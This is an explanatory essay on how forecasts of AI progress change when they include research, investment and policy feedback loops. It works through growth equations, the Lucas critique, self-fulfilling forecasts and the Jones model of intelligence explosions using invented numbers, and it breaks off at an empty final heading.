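# Feedback loops left out of AI forecasting models, and how adding them changes the forecast

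## What it means for a forecast to leave out a feedback loop

A forecast of AI progress usually starts from a trend. The forecaster takes a quantity measured over several years, such as the computing power used to train the largest AI models, fits a line to it and extends the line. More elaborate forecasts use equations to predict how capable AI systems will be by some date as computing power grows and algorithms improve. In both cases the forecaster has to decide what to explain within the model and what to assume. Research speed, investment and government policy are often assumed.

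A feedback loop is a chain of causes and effects that returns to its starting point. A forecast leaves one out when it holds constant something that the predicted progress would itself change. AI progress can change several such things. AI systems already help engineers build the next systems, developers raise money based on what their models can do, and the public and governments react to what they see.

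### Exogenous and endogenous variables

Economists call a variable exogenous when its value comes from outside the model and nothing in the model changes it. An endogenous variable gets its value from the model's equations, so it responds when the other variables change. *Economic Models*, Ouliaris's explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives government spending, tax rates and the weather as typical exogenous inputs. A model of inflation may need these inputs without having to explain them.

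A forecaster treats research speed as exogenous by assuming that AI algorithms improve threefold every year, whatever else happens. Research speed becomes endogenous once the yearly improvement depends on how much current AI systems help researchers. Investment is exogenous if spending on chips is set to grow at its past rate, and endogenous if next year's spending depends on the revenue and investor enthusiasm that this year's models generate. Policy is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a forecast that never mentions regulation still contains the exogenous assumption that the rules stay as they are. An endogenous version would make restrictions more likely as systems grow more capable or accidents accumulate.

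A model can also mix the two treatments. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) splits research productivity into a baseline set outside the model and a gain that depends on how capable AI already is.

Whether a variable is exogenous depends on the model. Ouliaris lists the weather as an outside input, which is sensible for a model of next year's inflation. In *All models are wrong*, a lecture on modelling social systems, Sterman (2002) uses the weather to argue that almost nothing is exogenous. He cites a finding that air pollution near the US east coast builds up over the working week, and that the chance of rain there is highest at the weekend. Nature has no seven-day cycle, so the likely cause is human activity. Similarly, a model of one small AI company can treat the price of chips as given, but a model of the whole industry cannot, because the industry's own orders move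 the price.

### Reinforcing and damping loops

A reinforcing loop is a chain of effects by which a change returns to strengthen itself. Such a loop does not always make growth accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates this with invented numbers. A system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. If the inputs double to 400 and yield 40 units of output, the system reinvests 4 and growth stays at 1%. If they instead yield 80, growth rises to 2%, and if 800 units of input then yield 320, it rises to 4%. In a weaker case added here, 400 units of input yield only 30 of output, so the system reinvests 3 and growth falls to 0.75%. Output adds to input in every case, so the loop is always reinforcing, but growth accelerates only when doubling the inputs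 more than doubles the output.

The links in a feedback loop may also fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that better performance on general tasks may not improve performance on the particular tasks that are bottlenecks in AI research, and that more research may not produce better systems.

In a damping loop, a change has effects that weaken it, as when heating warms a room until the thermostat switches the heating off. An obvious candidate in AI research is that each discovery uses up an easy idea, so the next one takes more work. Public resistance is another candidate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might speed up its own development, cites *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 US data-centre projects stopped by local opposition in the first three months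 of 2026. If the building boom provoked the opposition, this is a damping loop, although cancelled projects may reappear at other sites, so the count may overstate the lost computing power.

A feedback loop inside a system can cause damage that seems, to the people in it, to come from outside. Richardson's *Reflections on the Foundations of System Dynamics and Systems Thinking* describes a 1968 simulation by Jay Forrester, who founded the study of such loops in companies and cities. Forrester placed a company in an unlimited market. The company added production capacity only when its delivery delays exceeded a target, and it based the target on its own past delays. As deliveries slowed, the target slipped too, so the pressure to expand never became strong enough and customers left. Managers in that position would probably mistake this loss of customers for a shrinking market.

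For forecasts of AI progress, the loops that matter most are these:

- **The research loop.** Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI.
- **The investment loop.** Better AI attracts or earns money, which buys the computing power and data for better AI.
- **The policy loop.** AI progress or AI incidents lead governments or developers to act, which slows or speeds further progress.

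The policy loop can slow AI development or speed it up, because a government may restrict development if it fears an accident or subsidise it if it fears a foreign rival.

### How to express the strength of a loop

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input when the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its links, so a link with a low elasticity weakens every loop that includes it.

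The research loop acts through algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how much less computing power developers need to reach a given capability than they needed in a starting year. When A is 10, they need a tenth as much. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, for matching the accuracy with which OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 predicted text.

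Efficiency differs from capability, which researchers measure on other scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Better algorithms raise capability because they get more out of the same chips.

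### A worked example

The simplest model of the research loop is a single equation:

dA/dt = k·A^m

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises. The constant k sets the initial speed. The feedback exponent m is the elasticity of that speed with respect to A, so when A is 1% higher, efficiency rises about m% faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same equation but calls the exponent r. This is easy to confuse with Forethought's r, which stands for returns to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that 1% more research effort eventually yields. Both quantities have a threshold of 1.

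The equation has three growth regimes:

- With m below 1, A keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year, so growth is slower than exponential.
- With m at exactly 1, the percentage stays constant and growth is exponential.
- With m above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising without limit, which makes the growth super-exponential. In this equation it is also singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date.

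Other equations, such as Ord's example dA/dt = A·log(A), can give super-exponential growth without such a date. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Growth theory covers what pushes m above or below 1.

Let A start at 1 and k be 0.693 a year (the natural logarithm of 2), so that A doubles every year when m is 1. The exponents 0.8 and 1.2 are slightly below and above 1.

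| Years from the start | A if m = 0.8 | A if m = 1 | A if m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 32 | 368 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |

In the last column, A reaches infinity after 7.2 years. With m at 1.2, the first doubling takes 0.93 years and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. The times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into 7.2 years. With m at 0.8, the first doubling takes 1.07 years and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before.

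After one year, the slowest and fastest cases differ by about 10%, and nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to detect that difference. For example, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency across all stages of model development.

The columns look easy to tell apart by the third year only because the example fixes k. With real data, the forecaster must estimate k and m together, and an error in one can hide an error in the other. If m is again 0.8 but k is raised to 0.96, A reaches 5.07 after two years, the same as in the explosive case, and the two paths never differ by more than about 14% before then. After seven years, A is 71 with these values and 44 million in the explosive case. Measuring with one method over many years would work better than comparing methods, because a steady bias drops out of the trend,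 but it would also use up much of the period that the forecast should cover.

Ord argues further that if we allow equations other than this one, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because growth at higher levels of A may or may not be fast enough to make up for slow growth earlier. He still treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

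Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Real systems first run into limits in training data, in chips or in how quickly one round of improvement can be done. Forethought likewise describes accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. The explosive equation can still be useful. If A levels off only after growing a millionfold, the equation may describe most of the rise well, and some limit it leaves out must take effect by the date at which it reaches infinity.

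### Missing loops and misjudged loops

Including a loop at the wrong strength can be a far worse error than leaving it out. Suppose 1% more algorithmic efficiency speeds up later research by 0.5% without any help from AI, because experiments need less compute. Suppose it also makes AI systems 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.6%. The route through AI then contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so m is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 in total.

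A forecaster who leaves out AI's contribution to research will use m = 0.5 and, from the same starting point as before, predict that A is about 12 after seven years, when the correct value is 30. A second forecaster includes the loop but sets the last elasticity at 1.4 instead of 0.6, which makes m = 1.2 and the prediction 44 million. The second forecaster has a better description of how AI research works but makes a much worse forecast. So adding a loop does not by itself make a model more accurate. The modeller also needs evidence about the loop's strength, at least when m may be near 1.

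Nor does a missing loop always make a forecast too slow, because the missing loop may be a damping one. Ord gives the standard equation for growth that meets a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

If K is 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, A is 1.998 after one year, which no measurement could distinguish from 2. After seven years A is 114, compared with 128 under the plain exponential. After twenty years A has settled just under 1,000, while a forecaster who left out the second term would predict more than a million.

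Some forecasters deliberately leave out a damping loop and say so. Forethought gives a chance of about 50% that improvements in software alone could sustain accelerating progress once AI has fully automated the work, "putting aside any human actions to slow AI progress". This forecast is conditional on people not acting to slow progress. Forethought adds that the chance is lower when everything is considered, so readers at least know to adjust the figure downward.

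Other omissions make little difference over a short period. Cunningham and colleagues leave the wider economic loops out of their main calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect those loops to be slower. That seems safe over a year or two, but over ten years a slow loop has time to complete more than one cycle.

Errors from several missing loops can also cancel for a while. A trend line that ignores both AI's help to researchers and public resistance to data centres may stay roughly accurate as long as the two effects balance. Modellers usually estimate their coefficients from historical data, as Ouliaris notes, but data from years when both effects were weak give little information about which will be larger once both are strong.

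## The Lucas critique and what it says about extrapolating AI trends

A coefficient estimated from past data may not hold in later years. Economists argued about this problem long before anyone extrapolated AI trends. By the early 1970s, many of them evaluated policies with large econometric models, systems of equations with coefficients estimated from past data on spending, wages and prices. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that simulations with these models could give no useful information about the effects of a new policy. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique.

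Lucas wrote the models he was criticising in a general form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the set of exogenous variables, including policy, and ε is random shocks. The coefficients, θ, are estimated from past data. To judge a policy, the economist enters a new path for x and keeps θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ reflects the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on how they expect x to change. If the government adopts a new rule for setting x, the best decisions for households and firms change, and so does θ. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

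An economist with unlimited data from the old policy could learn θ under that policy exactly and still mispredict the effects of a new policy. Lucas proposed treating θ as a function of the policy rule and estimating that function, which is much harder if the data come from years with only one rule.

The errors can be large. Lucas gave the example of an investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes. Earlier estimates of its effect assumed that firms expected the credit to be permanent, but firms that expect it to end soon have a reason to buy while equipment is cheap. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% yearly depreciation. Switching it on raised the capital that firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit calculation implied. He expected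 that modeling investment delays more realistically would lower the ratio somewhat.

### A worked example with inflation and unemployment

The best-known application of the critique is to the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, a firm sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise faster than expected, each firm mistakes part of the increase for stronger demand for its product and produces more. Inflation that everyone expects doesn't mislead firms, so it doesn't raise production.

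A simplified version with invented numbers, all in per cent, is:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people expect 2% inflation throughout the years that the data cover, while actual inflation varies between 1% and 3%. Unemployment then varies between 5.5% and 4.5%. An economist who plots the two against each other will find a perfect fit:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

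According to this line, the government can lower unemployment to 3% by raising inflation to 6%. The table compares this prediction with what happens.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment predicted by the line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| The government raises inflation | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| People come to expect it | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
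| The government lowers inflation again | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The line is right at first, so an economist who checked it soon after the change would conclude that it still held. Once expectations catch up with inflation, the data follow a different line, unemployment = 8 − 0.5 × inflation, and the government would need 10% inflation to reach 3% unemployment again.

Only the intercept changes in this example, from 6 to 8. In Lucas's fuller model the slope changes too. When the general price level becomes more erratic, firms attribute more of any price rise to general inflation, so they respond less to the rise.

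### How well the critique has held up in tests

Economists have tested whether coefficients move enough to matter. They find a date when policymakers changed their behaviour and check whether the equation describing the public changed too. If its coefficients stay the same, the policy variable is "super-exogenous" to that equation, and a forecaster can keep using the equation under the new policy.

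Favero and Hendry applied such a test to British data in 1992, and Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, explains what they found. The process that generated the money supply had clearly changed, but a single equation for the public's demand for money fitted the whole period. That equation included expected inflation, which should depend on how the money supply behaves. If people had rational expectations, meaning that they forecast with the true probabilities, the equation should have stopped fitting when that process changed.

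Other studies gave similar results. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found almost no empirical evidence for the critique.

A test that finds no break is informative only if it would have detected a break that did occur. Hendry (2000), an opponent of the critique, provides some of the best evidence for taking it seriously. In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, he simulated a small economy for 120 periods and reversed the sign of three of its four response coefficients halfway through, while keeping the averages of its variables the same. Even at their most sensitive, standard tests detected the change in fewer than 25% of the simulated histories. A model fitted across both halves could still get the direction of a policy's effect wrong.

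Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified a related weakness in the usual tests for instability. The tests assume that the size of an equation's random errors stays constant, but a change in policy can alter it as well as the coefficients. They simulated an economy in which the central bank began to respond much more strongly to inflation, as the US Federal Reserve did around 1980, and the usual tests had little power to detect the resulting instability. When they allowed for changes in the size of the errors, they found the instability in both the simulated and the actual US data.

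The critique may also be correct but have had small effects so far. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, argues that the fitted equations looked stable because past changes in US monetary policy were modest and the equations were not very sensitive to them. If so, their stability is weak evidence that they would hold after a much larger change.

#### Hendry's alternative explanation

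Hendry accepts that econometric forecasts often fail badly but gives a different reason. He separates the forecast error into eight sources and shows that most of them average out to about zero. The main exception is a shift in an average, such as the normal level of a variable or its normal growth rate. After such a shift, a model keeps predicting a return to the old average and misses in the same direction each time. A change in how strongly people react to events usually doesn't cause this kind of consistent error.

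Hendry adds that sensible people know this and forecast with simple rules that recover quickly after a shift. One such rule is to expect the next change to equal the last one. The rule stays the same when policy changes, so Lucas's mechanism does not operate. Hendry cites a study of the Norwegian central bank's model. The bank's model forecast best over a single stretch of twelve quarters. When the researchers split the same period into three stretches of four quarters, so that more forecasts began soon after a shift, the simple rule most often forecast best.

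The two explanations overlap more than Hendry's conclusion suggests. In the inflation example, the change in expectations moved the intercept from 6 to 8, which is a shift in an average. Hendry allows for this when he says that changed reactions might cause such shifts indirectly, so a forecaster who sees that an average has moved still has to find out why.

#### Farmer's answer

Farmer accepts the British result for the sake of argument but denies that it refutes rational expectations. In his example, today's price level p depends on the money supply m and on the price that people expect next period, and m follows a rule set by the central bank. Leaving out random shocks, the two equations are:

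p(t) = α × expected p(t+1) + β × m(t)

m(t) = μ × m(t−1)

If α is below 1, the only solution is p = β/(1 − αμ) × m. The coefficient on money depends on the policy coefficient μ, so it changes when policy changes. For instance, if α and β are both 0.5, lowering μ from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the coefficient on money from 0.83 to 0.63.

If α is above 1, many price paths are consistent with rational expectations. The equation for next period's price then has the coefficients 1/α and −β/α, which do not contain μ. An economist would therefore see no break after a change in policy, even though everyone forecasts rationally.

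One drawback of this answer is that something must determine which of the many paths the economy follows. Farmer proposes that people's rule for forming beliefs does so, which makes the beliefs part of the cause of the outcome. His models also need special conditions. In his simple market example, either the supply curve must slope down or the demand curve must slope up, the reverse of the usual assumptions.

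### Why pure prediction partly escapes

Economists who accept the Lucas critique often exempt forecasters who only want to know what will happen and have no power to change it. According to the blog post *Lucas Critique upside down* (2015), the reason is that a model's coefficients cannot respond to a forecaster who takes no action.

Lucas thought that his argument seldom mattered for short-term forecasts. He noticed that professional forecasters did not treat their coefficients as fixed in practice. They re-estimated their equations often, made little use of data from before 1947 and adjusted the intercept after a run of errors in one direction. This let them follow changes in the coefficients without explaining them. The same method can give small errors for the next quarter and still leave unlimited uncertainty about the distant future, so a good short-term record is weak evidence for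 a long-term forecast. Lucas expected large, unpredictable errors in longer-term forecasts that ignored the systematic causes of change.

The exemption also depends on policy staying the same, and policy can change even when the forecaster has no power over it. In the inflation example, an onlooker who used the old line would have made the same mistake as the government.

*Lucas Critique upside down* disputes the exemption on other grounds. A forecaster with little data must make assumptions to estimate anything, so a theory of how people behave may be as useful for prediction as for policy. This applies to AI trends too, since many rest on a few years of data.

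### AI doubling times as fitted coefficients

Like the line through inflation and unemployment, the doubling time of an AI trend is a reduced-form relationship, a pattern fitted to past data without modelling the behaviour that produced it. For example, most of the data used to estimate how quickly METR's time horizon doubles come from years when humans did nearly all AI research and spending on it grew rapidly, so the estimate reflects those conditions as well as the technology.

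Suppose that returns to research are 0.5, so that research effort must quadruple for algorithmic efficiency to double. Effort includes staff, computing power for experiments and any work done by AI. If effort doubles every 6 months, efficiency doubles every 12 months, and the past data form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If funding growth then slows and effort doubles only once a year, the doubling time of efficiency eventually rises to 24 months. If AI instead takes over enough of the work for effort to double every 4 months, the doubling time falls to 8 months.

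Returns to research are 0.5 in all three cases, but the doubling time ranges from 8 to 24 months. The forecaster who extrapolates a 12-month doubling time is in the same position as the economist with the perfect fit between inflation and unemployment. As in Lucas's argument, a trend's coefficient changes when the conditions behind the trend change, and you can't tell from a good fit to earlier data that this will happen. Returns to research may not be constant either, for example if AI systems turn out to be better at some kinds of research than others. A forecast based on them still has the advantage of separating the effect of research effort from the effect of its productivity.

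AI forecasters also debate how far to trust trends. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) contrasts extrapolating from past capabilities with reasoning from first principles about factors such as the resources the human brain uses and how much training data is available. Erdil focuses on how hard different tasks are for AI, and Lucas on how people respond to a new policy, but both give reasons to look for the causes of a trend before extending it.

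#### Refitting the trend

A forecaster can also re-estimate the doubling time using only the most recent models, much as Lucas's contemporaries re-estimated their equations. This works well after a single change in the growth rate. Suppose the doubling time falls from 12 months to 8 and stays there. Extrapolating the old trend gives a fourfold rise over the next two years, but the true rise is eightfold. A forecaster who waits one year, sees 2.8-fold growth and expects the same again will predict the second year correctly.

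The method works less well if growth keeps accelerating. In the explosive case from the previous section, where the feedback exponent m is 1.2, algorithmic efficiency is 14.7 after three years and 57 after four. Repeating that year's 3.9-fold growth gives a prediction of about 220 for the fifth year, but the correct value is 368. A forecaster who refits every year still predicts too little each time, because growth in the coming year is always faster than the latest measured rate.

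#### Where the analogy fails

In the inflation example, the line holds until people's expectations change. The research loop does not depend on expectations, because an AI system that writes better code saves a researcher time whether or not anyone expected it to. The loop does not require new policy either, so the doubling time can change while every law and budget plan stays the same.

Lucas notes in a footnote that technological change also shifts the relationship between inputs and output, and he suggests modelling those shifts as a random walk, a series of unpredictable steps. A random walk would describe the research loop poorly, because the loop pushes research speed upward as AI improves. AI progress is already a variable in the forecast, so the modeller can include its effect on research speed in the equations.

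The Lucas critique usually exempts pure prediction, where policy stays the same. This exemption protects AI trends less well than economic ones, because an unchanged policy does not keep the coefficient fixed. Nor is it reassuring that tests of money demand failed to find the Lucas critique in economic data, since they measure whether people change their behaviour after a change in policy, not whether AI speeds up research. Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and expectations, but for the research loop, forecasters mainly need to know how much faster research goes as AI becomes more capable.

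The original argument fits the investment loop and the policy loop better. Investors decide how much to spend based on what they expect, so a spending trend from a confident period may not continue once confidence falls. Governments also act on what they expect AI to do, so light regulation in years when AI seemed harmless is weak evidence of how they will treat more capable systems.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

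Lucas argued that a new policy changes people's behaviour, and a published forecast can do the same. The forecast is self-defeating if people's reactions make it less accurate, and self-fulfilling if they help it come true. A forecaster with no power over policy can therefore still affect the outcome, as long as the people who have that power read the forecast.

An article at Econlib argues that the move from the gold standard to modern money should have made economic forecasting less reliable, because central bankers are now free to prove forecasters wrong. If a central bank sees a convincing forecast of recession and loosens policy in time, the recession does not happen.

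In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a public economic forecast can be correct if people react to it. That year, Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, which might lead voters to switch to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind. All three concluded that a correct forecast exists if outcomes stay within a limited range and the public's reaction is continuous, meaning a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

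Suppose AI progress over some period would be 10-fold if nobody published a forecast, and that governments take more precautions the higher the published forecast is:

outcome = 10 − 0.25 × forecast

If a forecaster ignores the reaction and publishes 10, the outcome will be 7.5. A forecast of 8 will be right, because 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 8. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

The condition about sudden jumps matters because laws often have thresholds. Suppose instead that the government bans large training runs if the forecast is 8-fold or more, and that the ban reduces progress from 10-fold to 5-fold. Any forecast of 8-fold or more then leads to 5-fold progress, and any lower forecast leads to 10-fold progress. No single published number can be correct, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the government will respond.

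A reaction that reinforces the forecast can make more than one forecast correct. If investors pay for new data centres only when the forecast is at least 8-fold progress, and progress is 10-fold with the money and 5-fold without it, then a forecast of either 10-fold or 5-fold would come true. This resembles Farmer's models, in which several outcomes are possible and people's beliefs determine which one occurs.

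A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing how to find it. Perdomo and colleagues studied this problem for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to borrowers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. The bank can retrain its model on the new data, but the new model changes the interest rates again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions, including that the data do not respond too strongly to the predictions.

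The AI example shows why the strength of the reaction matters. If the forecaster starts at 10 and then publishes each outcome as the next forecast, the forecasts are 10, 7.5, 8.1 and 8.0, and they soon settle at 8. With a stronger reaction, such as outcome = 20 − 1.5 × forecast, the correct forecast is still 8. But a forecaster who starts at 9 gets 6.5, then 10.25, then 4.6, and each correction makes the error larger. To find the correct forecast, the forecaster has to model the reaction instead of only learning from past errors.

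Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable prediction from the best one. A prediction is stable if retraining on the data it produces would not change it, but a different prediction might have a smaller error because it produces data that are easier to predict. A public forecaster who cares only about accuracy could therefore do well by steering people towards a predictable outcome, even a bad one.

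A conditional forecast like Forethought's, which sets aside deliberate slowdowns, avoids these difficulties. If governments act on the forecast and progress slows, the forecast was not wrong, because its condition was not met. But it becomes harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing a second forecast of how governments, investors and developers will respond, which can be checked against what happens.

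## When AI that speeds up AI research makes growth explosive in theory

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham and colleagues disagree that an explosion must follow. Each machine may be a better designer than the last and still take longer to make the next improvement, because the easy improvements have already been made. Growth explodes only if the designers improve faster than the problems get harder.

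### The Jones equation

Economists usually compare these two effects with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how technology grows:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Jones uses A for the level of technology in a whole economy, while models of AI research use it for algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ reflects how productive each one is.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same idea and all of them spend time coordinating. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see in the percentage growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

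growth rate of A = δ·L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A lowers its growth rate by 29%. A team of fixed size never stops making progress, but at a steadily falling percentage rate.

A growing team can hold the growth rate steady. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top of the fraction grows at λ·n and the bottom grows at β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A stays constant only when these two are equal, so:

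steady growth rate of A = (λ/β)·n

Growth tends towards this rate from either side. If A grows faster than this, ideas get harder to find more quickly than the workforce expands, and progress slows. If A grows more slowly, the opposite happens and progress speeds up.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. In this model, progress is exponential only because the number of researchers grows exponentially, and the model takes that growth as given.

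### Replacing human researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI can do all of AI research as well as people can. The amount of research labour then depends on how many copies of the AI a developer can run, which is the available computing power C multiplied by efficiency A. Ord substitutes L = C·A into the Jones equation and gets:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, everything in front of A is constant, and the equation reduces to the simple one for the research loop, with a feedback exponent m of 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1.

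When A doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, but ideas become 2^β times harder to find. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the result for λ = 0.6 and two values of β. In both cases, human researchers had been doubling efficiency every 12 months, and AI starts out doing as much research as the people it replaces.

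| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Past doubling time of efficiency | 12 months | 12 months |
| Past doubling time of the number of researchers | 14.4 months | 9 months |
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Feedback exponent m once AI does the research | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 7% shorter | 15% longer |
| Rise in efficiency over ten years of AI research | 135,000-fold | 77-fold |

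On the old trend, efficiency would have risen 1,024-fold in those ten years. So if β is 0.8, handing the research to AI on a fixed stock of computers leads to slower progress than continuing to hire people at the old rate.

A chart of past efficiency shows the same straight line whether progress will accelerate or slow once AI takes over the research, so curve fitting cannot distinguish the two cases. They differ in how fast efficiency had been growing relative to the research workforce. Once AI does the research, the workforce grows exactly as fast as efficiency. Progress accelerates if efficiency had been growing faster than the workforce, because the workforce then grows faster than before, and slows if efficiency had been growing more slowly.

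Cunningham and colleagues prove that when efficiency grows at a steady rate, the returns to research (r) equal that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort is hard to measure, however. If computing power for experiments has grown faster than staff, a forecaster who counts only staff will overestimate r. The method also becomes unreliable once growth starts to accelerate.

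#### How soon an explosion would come, and how visible it would be

Even with an exponent m above 1, an explosion can be far off. With an initial growth rate g, the equation reaches infinity after 1/((m − 1)·g) years. That is 14.4 years in the example with β at 0.5. If β were 0.59, m would be 1.01 and it would take 144 years.

The date also depends on how the initial doubling time is defined. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation with central values that put m at 1.39. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes these values and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. If efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months if that rate held constant, the equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months with growth speeding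 up along the way, growth must have started more slowly, and the equation reaches infinity after 19 months.

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could tell such an explosion from steady exponential growth. They assume an observer better informed than any real one, who sees every discovery as it arrives and knows the initial rate of discovery and how strong any acceleration would be. Suppose m is 1.39. If each discovery raises efficiency by 1%, their formula implies that the observer needs about 130 discoveries to keep the risk of error at 5%, and by then about 60% of the expected time before the explosion remains. If each discovery doubles efficiency, eight or nine discoveries are enough, but only about a tenth of the time remains. So a forecaster who waits for clear evidence of acceleration would get much less warning if progress comes in a few large steps.

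### Adding up several loops

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that also covers descriptions of research other than the Jones equation. They trace every path by which higher efficiency affects the speed of later improvement, multiply the elasticities along each path and add the products. The total is the feedback exponent m, so acceleration is self-sustaining when m is above 1.

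In the Jones equation with AI researchers, the direct path contributes 1 − β. The path through the number of AI researchers contributes λ × 1, because that number rises by 1% for each 1% rise in efficiency. The sum is 1 + λ − β, as before.

This version of the condition also covers the case where AI does only part of the work. Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, but suppose 1% more efficiency raises total research effort by only 0.5%, because people supply the rest. The total is then 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth fades even though r is still 1.2. To predict an explosion, a forecaster must therefore show both that r is above 1 and that research effort rises almost in proportion to efficiency.

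Several loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration may be strong enough together. Forethought adds the values of r for three loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips and builds more chips. In its conditional forecast, the chance is about 50% for software alone and about 90% for all three together. But the loops share some weaknesses. For example, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence turned out to help little with research.

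Developers can also reduce the total by moving AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues show that moving a constant share delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it, because m stays the same. The share has to rise with efficiency to change m. With the values from Chan and colleagues, growth becomes merely exponential if the developer diverts 47% of the AI workforce when A is ten times its starting level and 85% when A is a thousand times that level.

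### Why acceleration may be only a spurt

The elasticities may change as efficiency rises. Experiments may need more chips than a developer has, or AI may lack the judgement to choose good research directions, so that progress depends on a small number of people. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that ends for reasons like these a growth spurt.

One cause is that AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training a model takes two steps, each using half of the computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the computation for that step to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If AI cuts it to a hundredth, the total is 50.5 units. However much AI improves that step, overall efficiency can't more than double.

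In this example, the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improved step equals that step's share of the cost. It starts at 0.5, then falls to 0.09 after the tenfold improvement and 0.01 after the hundredfold one. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so the loop through AI almost disappears, however good AI is at improving that step.

A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If the programs that carry out a model's calculations already run at 50% of the maximum speed the chips allow, AI can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and least with work whose results are expensive to check, such as designing new models.

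Forecasters can mistake a temporary spurt in growth for explosive growth. The feedback exponent may be well above 1 for a time, and a forecaster who measures it then and assumes it is constant will predict explosive growth shortly before growth slows. The slowdown may also be temporary, since a later system might learn to improve the step that was holding progress back.

### Tadepalli's objection to counting researchers

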